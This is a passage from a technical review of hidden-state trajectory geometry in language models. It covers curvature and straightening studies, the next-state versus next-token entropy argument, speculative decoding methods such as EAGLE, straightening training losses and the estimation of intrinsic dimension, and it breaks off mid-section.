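Language models might show the same effect, since they are trained to predict the next token. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested this by treating each token as a frame. They ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions. At every layer, they measured how sharply the path turns from token to token and averaged the angles over each sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the path should bend less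 in the middle layers than in the early ones.

For comparison, they simulated 8,408 paths through independent random points and got an average angle of 119.99°, close to the chance angle of 120° derived above. Real sentences started near this angle in the first layer. The angle then fell toward the middle layers, by about 8° on average according to Hosseini and Fedorenko, which leaves it near 112°. In the later layers it rose again for many sentences, possibly because the model has to turn its states back into words.

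The drop depends on training. Untrained versions of GPT-2 XL and three other models, including the recurrent network RWKV, showed no systematic change across layers. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on a million tokens barely straightened its paths, but versions trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens straightened them progressively more. Larger models also straightened more than smaller ones. When Hosseini and Fedorenko disabled part of the attention computation in a single early layer, the paths straightened less, but disabling the feed-forward part did not have this effect. In a transformer, one position can affect another only through attention, so we would expect the effect to arise there.

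Sentences with less predictable words also had more curved paths in the middle layers, most clearly around layer 20. When GPT-2 XL continued the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences, its seven-token continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones from about layer 7 upward. This second result may add little to the first, though Hosseini and Fedorenko call it perhaps the most direct test of the hypothesis. Text that a model writes by picking probable tokens is more predictable than human text, and the first result already links predictable text to straighter paths.

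### What a turn of 112 degrees allows

A path that turns by 112° is straighter than chance, but it still partly reverses direction at nearly every token. Suppose successive steps have the same length s and the cosine of the angle between them is c. Predicting that the last step will repeat gives a squared error of 2s²(1 − c), while predicting that the state won't move gives s². Repeating the last step is therefore better only if c is above 1/2, which means a turning angle below 60°. At 112°, c is −0.37, and repeating the last step gives about 2.7 times the squared error of predicting no movement. The best prediction along the line of the last step would be to go back by about 37% of its length.

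So the model can't be extrapolating the whole hidden state in a straight line. It could still extrapolate within a few directions in which the path is nearly straight, but the average angle wouldn't show this if there were large back-and-forth changes in the other directions. The experiments on whole-state angles don't test that possibility.

Hosseini and Fedorenko themselves offer a rival explanation, that training on text prediction may simply favor models that carry slowly changing information, such as the topic. Slowly changing states have straighter paths even without any extrapolation. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, calculate this effect for a process where each state keeps a fraction φ of the last one and adds noise. The average turning angle is arccos((φ − 1)/2), the formula given above for correlated neighbours,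 which is 112° when φ = 0.25. The whole drop in GPT-2 XL is therefore about what we would see if each state kept a quarter of the one before.

Xu and colleagues used the formula to estimate curvature in the brains of nine people listening to stories. The estimated angle fell by a median of 3.3° between the auditory cortex and the prefrontal cortex, which handles higher-level language information. But they calculated these angles from the speed of change, so the brain data can't distinguish slow change from a persistent direction. Their results for WavLM, a network trained on speech, are more informative because they measured its angles directly. The angle fell by roughly 40° across its layers, more than the formula predicted from the speed of change, so slow change doesn't fully explain the drop in that model.

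### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

If straight paths help a model predict, it should be more certain after a straight stretch than after a bend. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) tested this token by token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They compared the entropy of the next-token distribution with contextual curvature, the average of the three most recent turning angles, which involve five hidden states. The test texts were story passages whose last word people can guess only from the whole passage, and a set of single sentences.

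In GPT-2 XL, average curvature was lowest near layer 23 of 48, and its correlation with entropy peaked at about the same depth. Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern. But the correlation was only about 0.15, so curvature accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. King and colleagues point out that a single number can't capture much of what a hidden state contains. The length of the states and the length of the steps had weaker links to entropy, or links that appeared only in later layers. Windows longer than three angles did not improve the prediction.

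They then traced the correlation through Pythia's training, using copies of the model saved between 0% and 70% of a 300-billion-token run. Up to 0.07% of the run, the paths were about equally curved at every layer, and their curvature was hardly related to entropy. At around 0.7%, curvature dropped in the early and middle layers, and its correlation with entropy rose sharply. Much else changes in a model during the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show that one change caused the other.

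For a causal test, King and colleagues pushed a single hidden state at a middle layer (layer 21 in GPT-2 XL, layer 11 in Pythia) by a fifth of the length of its next step, then let the model finish the computation. They drew 300 pushes per token from each of five sets of directions:

- any direction in the whole space;
- a random plane;
- the plane in which hidden states in general vary most;
- the plane in which the steps of this particular text vary most;
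- the plane spanned by the two most recent steps.

For each set, King and colleagues correlated the change in curvature with the change in entropy. The first three sets showed no reliable correlation, even after the researchers reweighted the samples so that all sets produced similar changes in curvature. Pushes along the text's own steps did show a reliable correlation. The effect was largest in the plane of the last two steps, where bending the path raised entropy and straightening it lowered entropy.

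This is better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the angle. In the plane of the last two steps, straightening the path means pushing the state further along the step before last, and bending it means undoing part of that step. Because that step holds what an earlier token contributed, strengthening or weakening it could change the model's certainty even if the angle itself had no effect. The result also reversed in Pythia's late layers, where pushes that increased curvature lowered entropy. King and colleagues found that these pushes scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens, so they regard the reversal as disruption and not as a real geometric relationship.

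In their last experiment, they trained 12-layer GPT-2 Small models from scratch on 100 million tokens, with a penalty for curvature at layers 7 and 8, a reward for it, or neither, using three random starts for each condition. The penalty made the paths straighter and the reward made them more bent, but the models predicted held-out text about equally well. Models trained with the penalty had lower entropy than the ordinary ones on all three test sets, and models trained with the reward had higher entropy on two of the three.

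The differences were small, and King and colleagues calculated them only for sentences on which both kinds of training had moved curvature in the intended direction. A straighter model with lower entropy and the same prediction loss is more confident but no better at predicting. This is consistent with a link between curvature and certainty, but it does not support the stronger idea that straightening improves prediction. King and colleagues leave open whether the change makes a model's confidence more accurate.

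### Where context straightens the path

Training might fix how much a model straightens paths, or the model might straighten them further as it picks up the pattern of the text it is reading. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, looked for the second effect in Gemma-2-27B before any training as an assistant. They measured straightening as the drop in average turning angle from the first layer to a given later layer.

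In 600 story passages, straightening increased from the early layers, peaked at layers 15 to 25 and declined toward the final layers, as in GPT-2 XL. Shuffling the tokens within each passage removed most of the straightening, so the effect depends on the structure of the text and not just on which tokens occur.

In the next test, Hosseini and colleagues made an artificial language by placing 36 common words at random on a 6 × 6 grid and writing sequences that moved from each word to a neighbouring one. The model couldn't have learned the grid in training, so it had to infer which words were neighbours from the sequence. After up to 1,024 tokens, it gave clearly higher scores to neighbouring words than to others, and the paths over new five-word walks had become straighter. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.87 with the gap between the scores for neighbours and non-neighbours,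 and at 0.99 with the neighbours' scores alone. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, and both quantities grow with context length, as would be enough to produce a high correlation between any two quantities.

A harder version of the experiment is more convincing. Each of 16 hidden grid positions stood for four related words, and the walk produced one of the four at random each time it reached that position. Hosseini and colleagues also left certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions out of the context. The model still assigned high scores to the missing pairs, and the paths through them straightened too. The straightening therefore doesn't require the model to have seen the particular sequence before.

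We should still be careful about calling this extrapolation. Suppose the hidden states came to mirror the words' positions on the grid. Away from the edges, a random walk is equally likely to continue, turn left, turn right or go back, so the average cosine between successive steps is 0 and the turning angle is 90°. Learning the map perfectly would therefore bring the angle down from 120° toward 90°, even though the direction of the next step would remain unpredictable. The next word becomes easier to predict here because it must be close to the current one.

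Hosseini and colleagues found that straightening no longer tracked performance in question-and-answer tasks. In one, the model saw eight examples of a country followed by its capital and then had to name the capital of a ninth. The path over the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with more examples. The path over the question became more curved after the first example, and the curvature over the answer didn't change, although the analysis included only cases the model got right. In other tasks of this type, such as picking the last of five items, the curvature over the answer didn't change consistently either. With riddles, the path over the list of options straightened after eight examples, while the path over the answer became more curved.

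Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model uses different methods for different tasks, and that its path straightens when it continues a sequence whose structure it has learned. The results on riddles and capitals do rule out straightness as a general sign that a model is solving its task. A model can produce "Riga" after "Latvia" by looking up a fact, which doesn't require the states for the question and the answer to lie on a line.

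### Extrapolating from the last three words

In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) tested extrapolation more literally. For each word, Barenholtz fits a straight line to the hidden states of the three words before it, extends the line by one word, and measures the distance to the word's actual hidden state, called the trajectory extrapolation error. Barenholtz wanted to explain how long people take to read each word, which researchers usually predict from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it.

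The main data were 845,479 reading times from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time. At layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, the correlation between extrapolation error and surprisal was only 0.044. Words high in surprisal but low in extrapolation error took about 4% longer to read than words low in both. Words low in surprisal but high in extrapolation error took about 0.8% longer, and were often connecting words such as "and", "as" and "that", which are easy to predict but open a new part of the sentence.

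*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also finds that the path changes at such boundaries. As a language model read stories, its path straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence, then surprisal and step length peaked on the first word of the next. An average over a whole text hides these changes.

Extrapolation error makes a small but statistically detectable contribution to reading times. Barenholtz compared models by AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra variables. Adding extrapolation error to a model that already included surprisal improved the score by 2.5 points for GPT-2 Small on the full set of stories, and by 67 points for Pythia-160M and 13 points for Pythia-410M on a sample of 100 readers. The effect also appeared in 24 garden-path sentences, but it weakened once the analysis included a separate average reading time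 for each sentence.

The near-zero correlation with surprisal does not necessarily contradict the link between curvature and predictability, because the studies measure different things. Surprisal measures how unexpected the current word is, while King and colleagues' entropy measures uncertainty about the next word. Extrapolation error is also a distance, so it grows with the length of the steps, which a turning angle ignores.

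Extrapolation error also depends heavily on the earlier words. A line fitted to three states and extended one step predicts the next state as 4/3 of the last plus 1/3 of the middle one minus 2/3 of the first. If the states were independent, the squared error would average 10/3 of a state's mean squared distance from the centre of the cloud. The current word would account for 30% of that error and the previous word for 53%. Because the measure depends mostly on earlier words, it can't be expected to follow the current word's surprisal closely, which may explain much of the 0.044.

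### Straighter than chance, with hardly any persistence

Barenholtz also tested whether the path keeps its direction, by taking the direction of the line through the last three words and computing its absolute cosine with the step to the current word and with each of the next three steps. At layer 6, the cosine was 0.44 for the current step, then 0.10, 0.08 and 0.08. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would average 0.029. Barenholtz concludes that the path loses its direction within one word at the "predictive layer" (here layer 6, not the output layer), and that each word is in effect a fresh computation.

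The first value, 0.44, should be compared with 0.50, the value for independent points, rather than with 0.029. The line through the last three words runs from the first of them to the last, and the step to the current word starts from that same last word. For independent points, this shared state makes the cosine −1/2, by the same algebra that gives the turning angle of 120°, and ignoring the sign gives 0.50. The measured value is slightly lower, so it is not evidence of short-lived persistence.

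All these figures fit the simple process in which each state keeps a fraction r of the last and adds fresh noise. The cosine between the three-word line and the current step is then −½√((1 − r)(1 − r²)), and the cosine with the following step is r times that. With r = 0.2, slightly less than the quarter that an angle of 112° implies, the process gives nearly the measured numbers:

| Measure | Independent points | r = 0.2 | Random walk | Measured |
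|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle, middle layers of GPT-2 XL | 120° | 114° | 90° | about 112° |
| Three-word line and current step, layer 6 of GPT-2 Small | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Three-word line and next step | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Five-word line and current step | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.39 |

Barenholtz reports the cosines without their signs, and chance variation slightly raises the values near zero. In the middle layers, then, a path can be straighter than chance and still have no persistent direction. Each state slightly resembles the last, which brings the turning angle down from 120°, but steps don't tend to continue in the direction of the step before. Persistence would require a turning angle below 90°, and none of the averages for GPT-2 XL is close to that.

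The missing sign also affects the interpretation of another of Barenholtz's results. At layer 6, words with higher surprisal had lower reported cosines with the recent direction (correlation −0.10), which Barenholtz takes to mean that surprising words disrupt the path. But if the underlying cosines are negative, as the table suggests, a lower reported value means that the path doubles back less. Surprising words would then make the path slightly straighter, the opposite of what Hosseini and Fedorenko found for whole sentences. Reporting the signed cosines would settle the question.

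The last layer behaves differently, with a cosine of 0.61 for the current step and 0.54 for each of the three steps after it. Barenholtz describes this as persistent directional structure, but if the path changed course gradually, the cosine should decline with distance. We would expect a constant value if most steps lay along one shared axis, some forward and some backward, and the last layer of GPT-2 has the kind of dominant coordinates that would create such an axis. Standardising each coordinate before measuring the cosine would show how much of the 0.54 remains.

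## Predicting the next hidden state against predicting the next token

Straight-line extrapolation predicts token-axis paths badly, but a trained network might find regularities that a line misses. Since 2024, engineers have built faster text generation methods on the claim that a model's next hidden state is easier to predict than its next token. We can make this claim exact enough to test by asking whether a predictor given the model's weights and the whole visible context is any less uncertain about the next hidden state than about the next token.

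### The entropy of the next state

Suppose that after "The train left the", a model gives "station" 60%, "platform" 20% and "depot" 20%. The entropy of the next token is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1.37 bits. Under greedy decoding, which always picks "station", it is zero.

Now fix a layer and consider the hidden state that the model computes once it has read the new token. The context and the weights are fixed, so this state is a function of the token alone. Three possible tokens lead to at most three possible states, and the state for "station" occurs 60% of the time. A function can merge outcomes but can't add new ones, so

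H(hₜ₊₁ | cₜ) ≤ H(xₜ₊₁ | cₜ),

where H is the entropy, cₜ the context, xₜ₊₁ the next token and hₜ₊₁ its hidden state. If "platform" and "depot" led to the same state, the state's entropy would be 0.97 bits. If all three tokens lead to different states, both entropies are 1.37 bits. The same reasoning applies to a hundred tokens and the hundred states that go with them. The path is never more uncertain than the text, and it is less uncertain only where different tokens produce identical states.

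### Whether different tokens can share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never end in the same hidden state. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The result holds even though parts of a transformer discard information. Softmax, for instance, gives the same output if every score rises by the same amount.

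In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' last hidden states as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to exclude the first case, and they construct one. For prompts that differ in their last token, they switch off everything except the starting vectors. For prompts that differ only earlier, they make one attention head copy the first differing token to the last position. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same last hidden state. A step of gradient descent can't squash a region of weights with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't create such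 collisions either.

The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions such as GELU, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It does not rule out deliberately built exceptions, such as giving two tokens the same starting vector. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers.

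Because hidden states are rounded to finite precision, some long texts must share a state. A state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model holds 65,536 bits, while each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible texts than possible states. The entropy argument still holds, because it only involves texts that differ in their final token.

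Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether different prompts can lead to the same hidden state. They took ten prompts whose last states were unusually close together, added each vocabulary token in turn to each prompt, and compared the resulting states. In Gemma3-1B, none of the roughly 343 billion pairs collided. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its states at one layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. In GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, including those made of random tokens.

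*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes, however, that transformers are invertible only for restricted inputs such as language, because many input vectors that correspond to no text can produce the same output. The entropy argument needs invertibility only for language.

Injectivity qualifies the earlier point that one hidden state is not the full state. In exact arithmetic, the last state identifies the whole context, so together with the next token it determines the next state. But the last states of different contexts can be very close. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest last-token states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a text needs the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. A practical predictor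 can therefore still use much less information from one hidden state than from the full context.

### Squared error and bits

Even if the path and the text have equal entropy, the errors can differ in size, because a guess about a vector can be nearly right. Suppose the next token is one of two, each with probability 1/2, and that the two resulting states a and b lie a distance D apart. A guess g has an expected squared error of

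D²/4 + |g − (a + b)/2|²,

so the best guess is the midpoint, with an error of D²/4. For unequal probabilities p and 1 − p, the best guess is the weighted average, with an error of p(1 − p)D².

Suppose two next tokens are equally likely. If they are "big" and "large", their hidden states may lie close together, say at a distance of 1, and the best guess at the next state has a squared error of 0.25. If they are "yes" and "no", with states 10 apart, the best guess has a squared error of 25. In both cases the next token has an entropy of one bit, and the best guess at it is right half the time. Yet squared error makes the path look a hundred times more predictable in the first case. That may be useful to know if "big" and "large" lead to much the same text, but it doesn't make the next token any easier to predict.

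Squared error also depends on the scale of the states, so doubling every state quadruples the error. Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high because hidden states share a common offset, which can give a constant guess a cosine of 0.99. A fairer score divides the squared error by the variance of the possible next states. By that score, a choice between "big" and "large" is as unpredictable as one between "yes" and "no", because in both cases the best guess leaves all of the variance unexplained.

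The prediction that minimizes squared error can also be a poor guide to the text. The model never reaches the midpoint between the "yes" and "no" states after either word. The vocabulary scores depend linearly on the final state, so the midpoint gives the average of the two sets of scores. Softmax turns this average into the geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose "great" has a probability of 89% after "yes" and 1% after "no", "sorry" has the reverse, and "well" has 10% after both. Averaging the probabilities would give 45%, 45% and 10%. The midpoint state gives 33%, 33% and 35%, which makes "well" the most probable token although it is unlikely after either word.

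### Drafting text with a small model

Speculative decoding provides a practical test of the two kinds of prediction. A large model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them at once. If the large model gives a proposed token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). For example, if the draft model proposes "station" 80% of the time and the large model gives it 60%, the system accepts three-quarters of those proposals, so "station" appears 60% of the time. After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model does. The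 final text has exactly the distribution that the large model alone would produce.

*SpecForge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model as (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α), where γ is the number of drafted tokens and α is the chance of accepting each. With four drafted tokens, this is 3.4 for α = 0.8 and 2.3 for α = 0.6. Dividing this by 1 + γc gives the speed-up, where c is the time a draft step takes relative to a pass of the large model.

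In speculative decoding with sampling, the draft model doesn't have to guess which token the large model would randomly draw. If its probabilities matched the large model's exactly, the system would accept every token it proposed, however uncertain the text. The acceptance rate therefore measures how well the draft model imitates the large model's calculations, not how uncertain the next token is. Hidden states could help with that imitation even though they don't reduce the next token's entropy.

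### EAGLE and the chosen token

In *EAGLE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) drafted hidden states instead of tokens, claiming that sequences of hidden states are more regular than sequences of tokens. They used the hidden states from which the model computes its vocabulary scores. They also noted that the next state depends on which token the model draws, such as "am" or "always" after "I".

The draft model is mainly a single transformer layer, with 0.24 billion trainable parameters when the large model has 7 billion. It receives the hidden states so far and the tokens shifted one place ahead, so its input includes the token just chosen. It predicts the next hidden state, and the large model's own output matrix turns this into token probabilities. The system draws a token, adds it and the predicted state to the input, and repeats. The training loss is the sum of a smooth L1 loss on the state,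 which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and the cross-entropy of the token probabilities, weighted by 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues compared draft models with different inputs, using Vicuna 7B and greedy decoding. Generation was 1.5 times as fast as normal when the draft model took tokens as input, 1.9 times as fast when it took hidden states, and 2.8 times as fast when it took hidden states plus the chosen token.

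States are a better input for the draft model whether it predicts states or tokens, because they contain the results of all the large model's layers, which a one-layer draft model couldn't reproduce from the tokens. The increase from 1.5 to 1.9 therefore doesn't show that states are easier to predict. In their detailed comparison, Zhang and colleagues describe the advantage of states over tokens as slight.

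The jump to 2.8 fits the entropy argument, since the next state is fully determined once the draft model has the token. Adding tokens without the shift, and so without the newest one, helped only modestly. But the tests used greedy decoding, where the last state already determines the next token, so there was no randomness for the token to resolve. The likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of conversations, ShareGPT, that the large model had not written. From a given state, those conversations could continue in several ways, so a draft model without the token had to learn something like the midpoint in the "yes" and "no" example. It also had to work out the most probable token by itself. Training a state-only draft model on the large model's own greedy text would show how much each cause contributes.

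Another disadvantage of predicted states is that their errors feed into later predictions. For Vicuna 7B, the acceptance rate was 79% when all the input states were real, 74% when one was predicted, and between 67% and 73% when two to four were. Tokens are discrete, so a correct token in the input contains no small errors. Sampling also reduced the speed-up, which for LLaMA2-Chat 13B ranged from 3.0 to 3.8 on three test sets under greedy decoding and from 2.7 to 2.9 at temperature 1.

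Li and colleagues still describe EAGLE as resting on the hypothesis that hidden-state paths are "smoother and more predictable" than the jumps between tokens. The turning angles and fitted processes in the previous section suggest otherwise. Neighbouring states are correlated at about 0.2, so the last state alone would explain only about 4% of the variance of the next.

### Why EAGLE-3 changed the target

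EAGLE-2 kept the prediction of hidden states but changed how the system drafts alternatives. The draft is a tree of possible continuations, and EAGLE-2 extends the branches in which the draft model is most confident. *EAGLE-3* (2025) went further and stopped requiring the draft model to work in the large model's own hidden-state space. These are average results on five test sets for Vicuna 13B under greedy decoding:

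| Method | Space in which the draft model predicts | Speed-up | Tokens accepted per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | last hidden state of the large model | 3.05 | 3.96 |
| EAGLE-2 | the same, with an adaptive tree | 4.22 | 4.83 |
| EAGLE-3 | a separate space of its own | 5.51 | 6.62 |

In *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) point to a reason for the change. They say the main weakness of methods like EAGLE is the difficulty of aligning a small model with the large model's last hidden states. A draft model that must match every coordinate uses some of its limited capacity on coordinates that hardly affect the next token. EAGLE-3's draft model still uses the large model's states, along with other information, but it can form whatever intermediate vectors help it predict tokens.

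Error accumulation is the other likely reason. EAGLE trains its draft model mostly on real states and then runs it on predicted ones. EAGLE-3 runs the draft model for several steps during training, so that it learns to continue from its own earlier outputs. Li and colleagues call this training-time test and credit it with reducing accumulated errors. The table doesn't separate the several causes of the gain from EAGLE-2 to EAGLE-3. Training data also matter. When Li and colleagues trained an EAGLE-3 draft model on 1.4 million conversations instead of about 320,000, the number of tokens accepted per pass on mathematics problems rose from 2.82 to 3.48.

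### Drafting states without tokens

The most direct test of state prediction is to predict states without using the tokens. *Make Every Draft Count* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for practical reasons. In EAGLE, each state depends on the token before it, so a wrong token makes every later state in the draft unusable. The paper's system, Lyanna, computes a chain of states without the drafted tokens, so the chain stays usable after a rejection. The first step still receives the large model's real state and token. Lyanna adds token information later, when it turns each state into vocabulary scores and applies a correction that depends on the previous token.

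To see what this correction contributes, they measured acceptance at each step on condition that the system had accepted the token before:

| Version of Lyanna | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the real first token, without the correction | 90% | 73% | 64% |
| With the correction, without the real first token | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| With both | 91% | 80% | 70% |

The chance of getting through all three steps is 42% without the correction and 51% with both kinds of token information. Acceptance at the first step is nearly the same because the draft model has the real token in both versions. From the second step on, the chain without tokens has to account for every possible continuation at once, and acceptance falls faster. Chen and colleagues state that removing token information from the chain reduces accuracy.

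A 64% acceptance rate at the third step is high for a path that doesn't depend on its own tokens. But the system used greedy decoding and drafted up to four alternatives per step, so an accepted token didn't have to be the draft model's first choice. Lyanna produced up to 1.4 times as many tokens per second as the best competing system, mainly by recycling work and computing the vocabulary scores for the whole chain at once. This speedup makes state chains useful despite their lower accuracy.

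If uncertainty in the text limited drafting, fewer tokens should be accepted as entropy rises. *EntMTP* (Chen, 2026) examined this in Vicuna-7B using Hydra, which drafts tokens from the last hidden state. On school mathematics and coding problems, entropy-based measures were the best predictors of the next accepted length, but their correlations with it stayed below 0.22 in absolute value. In ShareGPT conversations, recent acceptances predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.49. A token such as the last digit of a long sum can be almost certain for the large model but still hard for a small one to work out.

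### Training for a straighter path

Instead of building a better predictor, developers can try to train the language model so that its path is more regular. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, describe two earlier losses of this kind. Semantic Tube Prediction picks three positions s < r < t at random and adds a penalty of

1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ).

Temporal Straightening, from work on planning, applies the same formula to successive steps. Both penalties are 0 for a straight line. They average 1.5 for independent points and 1 for a random walk, so a model can lower them considerably just by changing its states more slowly.

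Nguyen and colleagues object that an angle says nothing about how far the path strays. Their method takes a segment of text, draws a line between the hidden states at its start and end, and measures the perpendicular distance of each state from the line. They square this distance and divide it by the squared length of the line to get Vₜ. The training loss is the usual next-token loss plus λ times the average of

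softplus(Vₜ₊₁ − γVₜ − τ),

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is a smooth version of max(0, x), λ sets the strength of the penalty, γ is a number below 1 and τ is a small allowance. If Vₜ₊₁ never exceeds γVₜ + τ, then V stays below τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, for example, the path stays in a tube around the line whose radius is 32% of the line's length.

A path can stay in a tube without being predictable. By the algebra used for turning angles, independent points give V = 0.75, while V for a random walk averages 0.17 and peaks at 0.25 in the middle of the segment. A random walk therefore stays much closer to the line than independent points do, even though the direction of its next step can't be predicted. The line also depends on the segment's final state, which a predictor doesn't have until the segment ends.

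The reported loss is similarly uninformative. It settles near 0.69, which is softplus's value at x = 0. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as softplus's minimum, reached once the path satisfies the condition, but softplus falls toward zero for negative x. With γ = 0.95 and τ = 0, a random walk would give a loss of about 0.70 and independent points about 0.71.

The results on tasks are better evidence that the penalty is useful. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, meaning they trained them further on examples of a task. On school mathematics problems and short factual questions, accuracy with the penalty was about 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. It was also higher than with Semantic Tube Prediction, by 6 points on the mathematics problems and 4 points on the factual questions. The paths of the models trained with the penalty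 also strayed less from the line than those of the other models when generating text with the penalty switched off.

The penalty becomes harmful when it is too strict. Accuracy was 86.8% at γ = 0.95 but only 28.7% at γ = 0.8. If every state lay exactly on the line, the vocabulary scores at each position would be one fixed vector plus a multiple of another. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a path stays close to the line, the next-token distributions stay close to a family with at most two free parameters, which is far too few for a sentence that needs a noun in one place and a verb in the next. In another test, they didn't divide by the length of the line, and training shrank the states toward a point. This satisfied the penalty and made the hidden states easier to predict, but accuracy fell to 6.3%.

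Nguyen and colleagues report no loss in text quality, because the next-token loss followed the same curve with and without the penalty. But those are training curves, and the six benchmarks test tasks such as answering questions and translating requests into code, so the effect on longer, open-ended text is unknown. The entropy argument gives a reason to measure it: different tokens lead to different states, so a penalty can make the path more predictable in bits only if it also makes the text more predictable. King and colleagues' curvature penalty slightly lowered next-token entropy at about the same prediction loss, and a model whose path becomes more regular in this way may write less varied text.

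## How many dimensions a path occupies

A path that stays close to a straight line occupies little more than one dimension. Real token-axis paths occupy more, but published counts for language models range from about 2 to over 500. Much of that variation comes from the counting method and the number of points available.

### Three ways to count

The most common method uses principal component analysis. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along the principal components, the count is the smallest k for which

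(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) ≥ 0.95,

where r is the number of components with any variance at all. Researchers call this number d₉₅. It counts flat directions, so a circle needs two components even though one number fixes a position on it. It also depends on scale, so one very large coordinate can bring the count down to 1.

Nearest-neighbour methods count locally. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so a point's neighbours lie at more and more similar distances as d rises. TwoNN, a method from 2017, compares the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours:

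d = 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁)).

In one dimension, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, the halfway ratio is only 1.07, so a little noise changes the estimate a lot. The Levina-Bickel estimator applies the same idea to k neighbours:

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(rₖ/rⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j from 1 to k − 1.

The correlation dimension is the exponent d for which S(ε), the fraction of all pairs of points closer than ε, grows as εᵈ for small ε. In practice, it is the slope of log S(ε) against log ε, and estimating it requires many points. Successive points on a slow path are close only because little time has passed between them, so researchers often exclude pairs separated by less than a minimum time, called the Theiler window. *Qualitative dynamics of wavepackets in turbulent jets* (2016) describes this practice.

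Apart from that window, none of these formulas uses the order of the states. Shuffling a path leaves its dimension unchanged, so a dimension describes the region a path covers and not the way it moves. Simple paths show how far the counts can disagree:

| Path | Components for 95% of the variance | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 2 | 1 |
| Long random walk in many dimensions | 12 | 2 |
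| Independent points, with far more dimensions than points | about 95% of the number of points | as high as the number of points allows |

The 12 follows from the variance shares given earlier for a random walk and doesn't depend on the walk's length. The 2 arises because a walk ends up about √n step lengths from its start after n steps, so doubling the distance ε puts about four times as many of the walk's points within that distance of a given point.

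### How many points a dimension needs

The number of points limits the correlation dimension that anyone can measure. N points form about N²/2 pairs. Let E be the largest distance between any two of them. If the points fill d dimensions, the fraction of pairs closer than E/10 is about 10⁻ᵈ. To follow the slope over a tenfold range of distances, at least one pair must be that close, which requires N²/2 × 10⁻ᵈ ≥ 1. Ignoring the factor of 2, this gives the Eckmann-Ruelle limit:

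d ≤ 2 log₁₀ N.

A dimension estimated from N points over a tenfold range of distances can be at most 2 log₁₀ N. This limit is 5.4 for 512 tokens and 8 for 10,000. Measuring a dimension of 9 takes about 32,000 points, and measuring 20 takes ten billion. *Fractal Properties and Characterizations* (2020) gives the general limit as 2 log N / log(1/ρ), where ρ is the smallest distance used divided by the largest. An estimate can therefore exceed 2 log₁₀ N only if the range of distances is narrower than tenfold, and so narrow a range is weak evidence for a power law.

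An estimate near the limit may mean only that the true dimension is at least that high. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) finds that 500 points can still give useful lower bounds. Noise also pushes the estimate toward the dimension of the whole space. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends always showing the plot of log S(ε) and the part used to fit the slope, and warns that the error of the fitted line is not a confidence interval for the dimension.

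A path of T states has at most T − 1 components with any variance, so a longer answer can have a higher component count just because it is longer. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They recorded a state every ten tokens in six models trained for long reasoning and in their ordinary versions. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, then correlated it with the dimension of the path.

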